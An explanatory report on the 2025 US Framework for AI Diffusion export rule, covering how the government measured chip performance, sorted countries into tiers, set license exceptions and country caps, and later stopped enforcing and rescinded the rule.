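# The 2025 Framework for AI Diffusion and Its Rescission

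## How the United States licensed AI chip exports before 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that required a license to send advanced artificial intelligence chips to almost any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three groups, capped the computing power that most of them could buy, and let data centers exceed the caps if they met security conditions. It also put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, by then under Donald Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department did not formally remove most of the text until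 November 2026.

Between 2022 and 2024, the Commerce Department built a licensing system for AI chip exports that covered China first and then some forty other countries. The 2025 rule reused that system's measures of chip performance, country lists and program for approved data centers.

### Licenses, exceptions and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The EAR list controlled items, each with a classification code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, whether a controlled chip needs a license depends on where it is going.

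BIS grants licenses to exporters who apply, after a review that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. Some exceptions still involve the government. Under Notified Advanced Computing, an exception BIS created in 2023, an exporter who wants to send certain less powerful chips to China must notify BIS and wait 25 days, and BIS may respond that the sale needs a license.

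BIS also publishes the presumption it will apply when it reviews license applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they have a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. Neither guarantees the outcome, but a company deciding whether to sign a contract will treat a presumption of denial as close to a ban.

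Which presumption applies depends largely on the country groups in the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into lettered groups, and group D holds the countries that cause some kind of concern. Three of its columns matter for AI chips:

- D:1 lists countries of national security concern.
- D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology.
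- D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, China, Russia and Iran among them. BIS takes this list from the State Department.

A country can be in several columns at once, and BIS moves countries between groups. The United Arab Emirates was in D:4 when the 2023 chip rules took effect, but by August 2026 BIS had moved it from group D to group A, whose members mostly belong to the international export control arrangements.

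### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needed a yardstick that would not go out of date with each new product name. The one it settled on is total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and this step makes up most of the computation in AI models. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The product of the first two terms is the "teraFLOPS" figure on a manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length keeps the choice of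 number format from distorting comparisons between chips. The rule's example is a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,800 in either format.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when BIS wrote the 2023 rule, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but BIS counts only the dense figure. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which also comes to about 15,800 each. The TPP of a server or data center is the sum of the TPP of its chips.

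A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP reaches 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise wire together many small chips, each under 4,800. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must therefore be very large, more than about 810 square millimetres, to stay out of this category. Even then it falls into a second category, 3A090.b, for somewhat weaker data-center products. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming hardware.

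In what follows, "advanced AI chip" means a data-center chip in category 3A090.a.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required exporters to get a license to send China advanced chips or some of the machines that make them. BIS justified the rule by arguing that China's armed forces and intelligence services would use AI for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and weapons design, and that its security services would use it for mass surveillance.

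The rule could apply to chips made entirely outside the United States. Under the EAR's "foreign direct product" provisions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, US law covers a chip made in Taiwan if the chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both a performance limit and a limit on the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia built two products for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, that stayed under the second limit and so did not need a license under the rule. In 2023, BIS dropped that limit and introduced the TPP and density thresholds described above. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the change as aimed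 largely at such chips.

The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, also extended the licensing requirement to more countries. CSIS counted 43 additional countries across groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Countries that also appear in groups A:5 or A:6, two lists of friendly states, were exempt. BIS said it extended the requirement because of diversion, the movement of chips to a prohibited destination after a sale that looks lawful. CSIS cited Kyrgyzstan, whose small chip trade had suddenly jumped. The government had already begun restricting sales beyond China privately. According to The Express Tribune's *Biden cuts China off from more Nvidia chips*, Nvidia disclosed that it had received a letter in August 2023 restricting shipments of its A100 and H100 chips to some countries in the Middle East.

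The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) set a presumption of denial for the 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and for Macau. It set a presumption of approval for newly covered countries outside that group. Requiring licenses there was meant to show officials who was buying what in places from which chips might travel on to China.

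When license requirements depended only on the destination, a Chinese cloud company could open a subsidiary in a country with no requirement, fill a data center there with H100s and train its models on them from China. BIS closed this route with what this report calls the headquarters rule. From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a license to send a controlled AI chip anywhere in the world, even to a close ally, if it knew that the buyer or the buyer's ultimate parent company had its head office in a D:5 country or Macau. The table shows the rules from that date until January 2025.

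| Where the chip was going | Ordinary buyer | Buyer with head office or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 country or Macau | License, denial presumed | License, denial presumed |
| D:1 or D:4 country (not in D:5, A:5 or A:6) | License, approval presumed | License, denial presumed |
| Anywhere else outside the United States | No license | License, if the exporter knew of the connection |

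The headquarters rule in the last cell became the subject of a legal dispute. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, BIS moved the headquarters rule for the strictest category of chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in January 2025, and by 2026 exporters were asking whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

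The headquarters rule applied to the company that received the chips, so it did not cover remote access, in which a Chinese developer rented time on chips in someone else's data center. BIS asked for public comments on cloud rental in the 2023 rule but did not restrict it there.

### Approved data centers, September 2024

Even with a presumption of approval, exporters had to apply for a license and wait before shipping to a data center in Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan. On 30 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a faster route in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). A validated end user is a buyer the government has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without individual licenses. The program already existed for certain companies in China and India. The new version was for data centers in countries where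 advanced AI chips needed a license, except the D:5 countries.

The vetting was thorough. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an operator had to submit:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it;
- an account of its dealings with any organization on US blacklists;
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and the logging of activity;
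- an estimate of how much computing power each use of the data center would need;
- a plan to keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain.

To qualify, the operator also needed its government to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be safe in its territory. This requirement made each approval partly diplomatic and gave Washington some leverage over the host country's export policies, which officials also weighed.

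If a committee of the four departments agreed, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions, which BIS tailored to the risks of the case. Typical conditions barred access by anyone working for a blacklisted company and prohibited the operator from supplying computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern. US officials could inspect the site. Twice a year, the operator had to report its chip inventory, how it was using the chips, and its current customers. It could move the chips between its own approved sites but could not transfer them to anyone else in the country.

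BIS set no common ceiling on how many chips an approved data center could hold until three and a half months later, when the AI Diffusion Rule split the program into universal and national versions, each with numerical limits.

### Two reasons for a worldwide rule

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again cited diversion as one reason for going further. It pointed to press and other public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries, in a range of countries without controls, to buy chips covered by the EAR. BIS gave no names, quantities or dates in that passage. The omission matters because, since November 2023, such a purchase had already needed a license if the seller knew who owned the buyer. Some of the reported sales may have been legal when they took place, while others may have evaded the existing rule, and a second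 rule would not obviously stop those.

The better argument for a worldwide license requirement is that officials would know, before export, where the chips were going, who would own them and what they would be used for. Where no license is needed, nobody files an application, and BIS learns of a suspicious sale only afterwards, if at all.

BIS also worried about very large exports, which the existing rules did little to limit. Under the 2023 rules, a company in Malaysia or Poland with no parent in an embargoed country could import 100,000 H100s without applying for a license. A company in Saudi Arabia needed a license, but BIS presumed approval, and the published policy set no quantity above which that presumption ended. BIS had previously concentrated on keeping even small numbers of chips away from the military and intelligence services of particular countries. It now concluded that very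 large numbers were a risk wherever they ended up, because developers needed them to train the most advanced models. Leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and they planned to have far larger clusters (groups of chips that work together on one job) by 2030. If a cluster of that size were in a country with weak security, a hostile state could obtain a frontier model by misusing the chips or by stealing the finished weights, which a thief can quickly copy and send anywhere.

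BIS saw reasons to allow large clusters abroad. It wrote that American developers might need to build abroad for the country to keep its lead, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. So it looked for a way to allow large clusters in some places and not in others.

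## How the rule sorted countries into three groups

Before January 2025, whether an advanced AI chip needed a license depended on where it was going and who owned the buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every export, whether to Canada or Iran, and BIS then wrote exceptions and review policies that made the license unnecessary, obtainable or nearly impossible to get. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for CSIS, Harithas (2025) contrasted this with an earlier "simple line drawn around China and a small handful of countries". That understates the earlier system, which covered some forty countries by the end of 2023, but the method did change, since BIS now had to decide how to treat every country in the world.

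### The worldwide license requirement

The requirement applied to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between owners within a single country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the foreign direct product provisions worldwide, so US law now covered a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in France. BIS kept the shorter 2023 country list for the somewhat weaker data-center chips in category 3A090.b.

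Two license exceptions allowed much ordinary trade to continue. BIS widened an existing one, Advanced Computing Authorized, to cover every country except Macau and those in group D:5. It let exporters ship powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the fastest gaming cards. A new exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covered private companies that developed, made or stored the chips, so a server factory in Malaysia would not need a license for each delivery.

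The rule required a license for chip exports to Germany but excused almost every German buyer from getting one. BIS reasoned that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls received the chips. A general license requirement let the agency attach conditions to low-risk sales through license exceptions.

Experience with the 2023 rules also pushed officials towards a general system. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, uses G42, an Emirati technology company, as its main example. Washington granted licenses for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates only after months of negotiation, in which G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Officials considered the deal a success but did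 not want to repeat it country by country.

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal force while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for comments, and data centers had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the security requirements. Goods already on their way on 15 May could still be delivered under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June.

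According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies could use the new license exceptions as soon as the bureau published the rule. During the four months before the new license requirements applied, a university in Saudi Arabia could already buy a small number of chips without the license it had needed since 2023, while a seller shipping to Poland did not yet need a license.

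### Which countries went where

BIS put its most trusted destinations in a new list, paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to part 740 of the EAR. The list names the United States and 18 partners:

- Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and four Nordic countries (Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland).
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.
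- North America: Canada.

The United States needed to be on its own list because the rule also tested where a buyer had its head office. Without that entry, an American company's data center in Frankfurt would have failed the test.

The countries left off the list were more surprising than those on it. The list excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece, the Czech Republic, the Baltic states and Switzerland were missing, as were Israel, India, Singapore, the Gulf states, and every country in Africa and Latin America. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticized the rule for "fracturing the EU's internal market".

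Chips going to the 18 partners needed no license by default. BIS reviewed license applications for chips going to Macau or the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5 with a presumption of denial, as it had since 2023. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025) listed 21 embargoed countries besides China, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Iraq, Lebanon, Venezuela and Cambodia.

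All other countries formed the remaining group. A company there could buy a modest number of chips each year under a license exception. For larger purchases, its supplier had to apply for a license. BIS presumed approval until the country reached a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, after which BIS's policy was to deny applications.

In this residual group, the rule introduced a license requirement for Poland, Singapore and Israel. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses since 2023, so only the cap was new for them.

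A country could improve its position only partly, through paragraph (b) of the same supplement. That paragraph was for countries whose governments had given the United States security assurances, which could raise their cap by up to 100 percent. BIS published it with no countries listed. The preamble described how a country might be added to paragraph (b), but not to paragraph (a).

### How BIS chose the 18 partners

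In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for listing a country in paragraph (a). The country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies and partners.

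Six pages later, when explaining the controls on model weights, BIS listed the same countries but gave a different version of the second criterion, in which the ecosystem had to encourage uses of AI that might bring significant economic benefits. A country like Switzerland or Singapore could make a good case on economic grounds but would find it harder to show that its companies served American foreign policy. The White House summary used the foreign policy version, describing the partners as places with robust technology protection and "aligned" technology ecosystems.

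Neither document assessed countries one by one. The preamble did not state whether Portugal had failed on export enforcement, on its ecosystem or on both, or why Spain had passed. BIS also wrote a new list instead of reusing groups A:5 and A:6, whose members it had exempted in 2023, and the preamble did not explain why.

Outside observers therefore had to infer the reasons from the list itself. Winter-Levy saw three kinds of country on it: members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, countries with key roles in the AI supply chain (Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan), and close NATO allies. These categories cover nearly every country listed, but Ireland fits none of them, and "close" doesn't clearly explain why Spain was included and Portugal, also a NATO member, was not.

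*Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025), a Bloomberg report published a few days before the rule, offered another explanation. It cited unnamed sources who said the government wanted to concentrate AI development in friendly nations and keep more computing power in the United States and allied countries than in the rest of the world. If so, Washington could have left a country off the list without distrusting it, because eighteen partners may have been enough to hold most of the world's chips. BIS's published criteria do not mention this purpose, but it fits other parts of the rule, including limits on how much of their computing power American cloud companies could place abroad.

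### Where the word "tier" came from

The BIS regulation consists of a list of trusted destinations, a reference to group D:5 and Macau, and a review policy for everywhere else. It does not number these groups as tiers. The numbered names spread through the press before the rule was out. Hawkins and Leonard wrote on 9 January 2025 that it would create "three tiers of chip curbs", and credited the description to people familiar with the plan, so officials may have been using the word in private. At about the same time, the newsletter Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025) described a leaked draft dated 10 December 2024 and stated that "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3" were the writer's own labels.

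The law firm Covington called the rule a "three-tiered licensing framework" in *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). "First tier" now commonly means the United States and the 18 partners, "third tier" the D:5 countries and Macau, and "second tier" everyone else. These names are convenient but incomplete, because the rule considered the home country of the company that owned the chips as well as the country where the data center stood.

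### License Exception AIA

First-tier buyers could receive chips under License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). To qualify, a buyer had to be located in a first-tier country, and its headquarters and those of any ultimate parent company also had to be in first-tier countries.

BIS tested both where a cluster was located and where its owner was headquartered because it wanted the largest clusters in places with a low risk of theft, under owners it trusted. If the rule had tested only location, a second-tier company could have bought chips without limit through a subsidiary in Ireland, a route BIS had closed to Chinese companies in 2023. If it had tested only headquarters, a Japanese or American company could have built a cluster of any size in a country with weak security and few export controls.

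Law firms described this exception differently. DLA Piper (2025) wrote that it covered entities both located in the listed countries and owned by parties there, which matches the regulation. Covington referred to exports to the allies "and companies headquartered therein", which a reader could take to include those companies' sites elsewhere.

The buyer also had to sign a certificate, once, before the first shipment. For this purpose the buyer was the company that would own the chips, which might not be the company running the data center. It agreed, unless BIS authorized otherwise:

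- not to pass the chips to any end use or end user that the EAR prohibit;
- not to rent out the chips for training the most advanced closed models to any company located, or with its head office or ultimate parent, outside the first tier;
- not to transfer the chips to any such company.

The exporter had to tell the buyer the chips' classification code and state in writing, with every shipment, that it was using the exception. The rule's opening paragraph on the exception also required the exporter to submit the certificate to BIS before shipping, but a later paragraph limited that duty to sales to buyers whose chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The preamble also described it as a duty for "certain large orders". The narrower reading is probably right.

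The White House announced that "no restrictions apply" to chip sales to the 18 partners. This was nearly true of quantity, but the rule still restricted what buyers could do with the chips. A German cloud company could buy as many as it liked, but it needed U.S. permission to resell them to a Polish company or rent them to an Indian one for training a frontier model.

### Hard cases

The table combines the two tests. It leaves out small orders, which could ship without a license to any buyer with no connection to Macau or a D:5 country, and the data-center approvals that let companies exceed the caps.

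| Location of the data center | Head office and ultimate parent in the first tier | Head office or ultimate parent in the second tier | Head office or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | No license, with a certificate | License, approval presumed; unclear whether a cap applied | License, denial presumed |
| Second tier | License, approval presumed; unclear whether a cap applied | License, approval presumed up to the cap, then refusal | License, denial presumed |
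| D:5 country or Macau | License, denial presumed | License, denial presumed | License, denial presumed |

A Swiss company that wants to fill a data center in Frankfurt passes the location test but fails the headquarters test, so its supplier needs a license. Two of the regulation's review policies then fit the application. One presumes approval, with no limit, for exports to a first-tier country *or* to a company headquartered in one, and it fits because the data center is in Germany. The other presumes approval only up to the country cap, for exports to a second-tier country *or* to a company headquartered in one, and it fits because the company is Swiss. The two policies give the same result for a few thousand chips but not for 60,000, and it is hard to see which country's cap would apply, since BIS planned to count chips by destination and Germany had no cap.

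An American cloud company building in Poland has the same problem in reverse. Judged by its home country, it would be approved without limit, but judged by its location, it would fall under Poland's cap. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the cap as applying to buyers headquartered outside the first tier, which favors the company. But BIS explained on its web page that chips licensed to a company without approved data-center status would count against the host country's cap.

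The second reading fits the rest of the rule better. BIS had created a special approval for companies like this one, called universal validated end user status, under which each company could place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one second-tier country. A company would have had little reason to accept that limit if it could get an unlimited supply through ordinary licenses.

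Another reason not to read the review policies literally is that the presumption of approval for companies with first-tier head offices would then also cover an American company's data center in Beijing, where another paragraph presumes denial. BIS cannot have meant that, since it wrote that it was leaving the strict rules for destinations such as China unchanged. The drafting was loose, and the rule never operated long enough for BIS to correct it.

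If a company in Singapore had an ultimate parent with its head office in China, BIS presumed denial of a license wherever the chips were going, and neither the exception for small orders nor approved data-center status was available. This treatment depended on the location of the head office, not on the shareholders, so a company based in Singapore with Chinese minority investors and no parent in China belonged to the second tier.

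The rule made it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. Under the headquarters rule of 2023, a sale in Singapore needed a license only if the seller knew the buyer had a Chinese parent. Now the seller needed either a license or a valid exception for every buyer there. But the exception for small orders still relied on the seller to find out who the buyer was. The buyer had to certify that it had not yet received the full yearly allowance under the exception and promise not to pass the chips to prohibited users, but the required wording did not cover where its parent company was.

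## Limits on how much computing power a country could buy

From 2025 through 2027, each second-tier country could receive a total of up to 790,000,000 TPP of advanced AI chips under individual licenses. At 15,831 TPP per chip, that is roughly 49,900 H100s, which Harithas priced at about $1.25 billion. A country that reached the limit in 2025 could expect no more licenses until 2028, for which BIS had not set a limit.

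### How BIS counted

A supplier that wanted to ship chips to a second-tier country applied to BIS for a license, with a separate application for each country. It stated the order's total TPP and attached a purchase order or equivalent contract for that amount, which could be conditional on BIS granting the license. BIS presumed approval while the country's running total stayed within the cap. Each license added to that total, which BIS promised to publish online. Once licensed, the supplier normally had a year to ship.

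After the total reached 790 million, BIS would review applications under a "policy of denial". This wording was harsher than the "presumption of denial" for China in the same regulation. BIS probably meant the same thing by both, since it used "presumption of denial" in the preamble for large quantities of chips generally. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body for American chipmakers, also read the rule that way in its comments.

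Chips that a country received before 2025 did not count toward its limit. BIS's web page first gave 1 January 2025 as the start date, and by February BIS had changed it to 13 January, when the rule took effect. But BIS built its total from license applications, so it had no obvious way to record what countries such as Poland bought before 15 May, when sales there first needed a license. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggested that companies might report all these purchases the first time they had to comply.

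It was also unclear whether broken chips counted toward a country's cap. In the preamble, BIS described the cap as a limit on "installed base", meaning the chips in place at a given time, and wrote that chips a country lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale would stop counting. The regulation itself had BIS add up the licenses it had granted and did not provide for subtracting anything. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the cap made no allowance for one-for-one replacement of failed chips where the existing exception for replacement parts did not apply. Read without the preamble, the regulation counted both the failed chip and its replacement toward the cap.

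A government could get the cap raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. An exporter could also prompt talks by requesting a higher cap in its license application and giving contact details for officials in the buyer's country. BIS did not publish a list of the assurances it wanted or explain how it would decide the size of an increase.

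### Small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million at Harithas's prices. BIS considered such quantities far too small to train the most advanced models. Harithas and Patel and colleagues both read the rule as leaving these purchases outside the cap, since BIS counted only licensed chips against it.

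For this exception, the buyer was the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a group's subsidiaries shared one allowance. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's signed certificate within 30 days. It also had to notify BIS before a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A buyer that reached its yearly limit had to report that to BIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the ban on distributors. A manufacturer usually knows who will use the chips even when a distributor sells them, because it has to plan the data center's networking and power with the customer.

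Patel and colleagues called the LPP exception the rule's loophole. They argued that many smugglers probably already buy in small quantities, and that Huawei had used a complicated web of shell companies to obtain other restricted goods. A shell company that hid its parent would have had its own allowance. The exception also loosened the rules for countries covered since 2023. In return, BIS would have received records of the purchases, which would have helped investigators only if the names in them were real.

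The exception also meant that the cap did not limit a country's total stock of chips. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the full allowance for three years would have held about 51,000 H100s, more than the cap, without applying for a license. BIS could accept this if the chips stayed in ten separate places, since its concern was large clusters, but the risk was greater if smugglers later collected them in one place.

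### The same cap in newer chips

By the time BIS published the rule, Nvidia was replacing the H100 with faster products. The table converts the three limits into numbers of B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000, and GB300s, due in late 2025, which have a TPP of about 60,000. The cap figures come from Harithas, and the figures in the other two rows use the same conversion.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
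|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,901 | 21,987 | 13,192 |
| Country cap with full assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,802 | 43,974 | 26,384 |
| LPP, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | about 750 | about 450 |

Harithas then applied an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. On that trend, the cap would allow a country to buy only about 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027.

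By BIS's measure, 13,192 GB300s have the same computing power as 49,901 H100s, so a country with a fixed TPP cap could still run the same workloads with fewer, newer chips. But it would fall behind countries without a cap, whose computing power kept growing. As chips gave more performance per dollar, a country would also reach the cap with a smaller investment. Patel and colleagues estimate that a GB300 cluster large enough to use up a country's cap would cost around $1 billion.

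The cap was large compared with the computing power used to train earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was reportedly trained on roughly 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Harithas called the cap more than double that amount, but measured in TPP it was about six times as much, because an A100's TPP is only about 5,000.

### One country's purchases

Suppose a second-tier country has 10,000 H100s already in place at the end of 2024. Its purchases over the next two years might look like this:

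| Purchase | Route | TPP counted | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University buys 1,500 H100s, 2025 | LPP | 0 | 790 million |
| Private server factory receives 30,000 H100s to assemble and re-export, 2025 | Manufacturing exception | 0 | 790 million |
| Local cloud company buys 20,000 H100s, 2025 | License | 317 million | 473 million |
| American cloud company with approved status installs 10,000 B200s, 2026 | Its own allowance | 0 | 473 million |
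| Telephone company buys 5,000 B200s, 2026 | License | 180 million | 293 million |
| Second cloud company applies for 5,000 GB300s, 2026 | License | 300 million requested | 293 million |

The last order would exceed the cap by about 7 million TPP. The regulation set a presumption of approval up to the cap and a presumption of denial once the country had met it, but did not cover an order that would take the country from below the cap to above it. It would be sensible for the buyer to cut the order to 4,880 GB300s, which would leave the country room for a few dozen H100s.

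If a hospital group then asks for 3,000 GB300s in 2027, BIS's policy is to refuse. The group can get about 450 a year under LPP. It can also buy weaker data-center chips such as Nvidia's H20, which, as Rhodium Group noted, did not count against the cap. To get the full 3,000, it could apply for approved data-center status or persuade its government to negotiate assurances. A full doubling of the cap would make room for 13,192 more GB300s.

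The local cloud company could also apply for approved status and get its own allowance. BIS did not explain whether the 20,000 H100s the company already held would then stop counting toward the country's total. If they did, 317 million TPP would become available again to other buyers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that BIS could badly overcount the computing power going to countries that make chips. A separate BIS rule, published a day after the Diffusion Rule, presumed that many unfinished wafers and dies (the silicon pieces that become chips) were advanced AI chips. As they moved between countries for manufacturing, packaging and testing, they would add to each country's total. In the association's example, 0.9 million TPP would be counted as 2.7 million. But BIS had written that shipments under the manufacturing exception did not count toward the caps, which should have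 prevented most of this double counting. It would still have affected companies that could not use the exception, such as those under government control, and repair work, which the association said the exception did not cover.

### Which countries would have reached the cap

Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200s or 13,000 GB300s, built by one cloud company, could use up a country's entire cap. They named Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East as the places with the most to lose. Harithas's list was Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose AI plans all depended on getting more computing power. These judgments concern building plans rather than refused licenses, because the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before its new license requirements applied.

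Malaysia is the clearest case of a country building far more data-center capacity than the cap would have let it fill with AI chips. Patel and colleagues tracked about 3 gigawatts being built there within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024 to serve its users. They could see no use for so much capacity in one place except AI. Harithas reported that the country was on course to be the world's third-largest data-center location by 2026. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 49,900 H100s allowed under the cap would have needed roughly 64 megawatts, about 2 percent of what Malaysia was building. Newer chips deliver more TPP per kilowatt, so the cap would have filled an even smaller share with those.

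American cloud companies with approved status could have rented some of Malaysia's data-center space and filled it with chips that didn't count toward the country's cap. Patel and colleagues expected chip deployment to shift to those companies or to first-tier countries. They expected local data-center owners to lose business, though total chip shipments might barely fall. But Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the limits on approved companies would leave large markets such as India and Brazil short of chips.

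Most second-tier countries were nowhere near such numbers. According to Rhodium Group, defenders of the rule argued that its limits reflected where computing power already was, and that the few second-tier countries with ambitious plans had only begun to build. Harithas's figures, which place more than 75 percent of AI data-center capacity in the first tier, support the first point. But those figures are for the start of 2025, and the cap ran to the end of 2027. It would have made little difference to a country with a few thousand chips, but it would have constrained Malaysia almost immediately.

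### A fixed number in a growing market

BIS expected computing power at the frontier to grow quickly. Based on its forecast of training clusters, it scheduled the allowance for a single approved company in one country to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. The cap for a whole country stayed at 790 million, so it started out larger than one approved company's allowance and would have ended at less than a sixth of it.

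This is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that the licensing policy would let buyers in these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". The 2027 allowance was BIS's estimate of a cluster one generation behind the best, and a country relying on ordinary licenses could not have come close to it. BIS kept the cap tight because it wanted companies to accept the security conditions that came with approved status. This hurt buyers that were too small for the approval process but too large for LPP.

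The Semiconductor Industry Association also criticized the uniform cap, pointing out that India and Luxembourg had the same limit. That allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. A uniform cap makes some sense if the aim was to prevent a dangerous cluster, since 50,000 chips can train the same model in either country. But the cap applied to the sum of all licensed purchases, which in India might mean dozens of companies running ordinary services on separate clusters. A limit on the size of each cluster would have matched the stated risk more closely, though it would have been harder for officials to check. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank MP-IDSA, identified ambiguities in the method behind the allocations. BIS explained in the preamble how it set the allowances for approved companies, but not how it chose the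 country cap of 790 million.

The association also expected that, with a fixed amount to share, companies would rush to apply early and for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. BIS's requirement of a firm purchase order would have discouraged purely speculative applications, but a large cloud company with real orders could still have taken the whole amount.

To account for changing conditions, BIS planned an annual review with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It described this as a review of allocations "for subsequent years", and it had fixed the 2025–2027 cap in advance to give companies predictability, so the review was probably meant to set the caps for 2028 onwards. BIS could have amended the cap sooner, as it had amended its chip rules in each of the previous two years, but the text did not require it to.

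LPP's yearly limit had no growth built in either. The association called it "already outdated" in April 2025, when the TPP of some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled within two years. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described a later draft rule that set the threshold for its lightest treatment at 1,000 GB300s, or about 60 million TPP, more than twice LPP's yearly limit.

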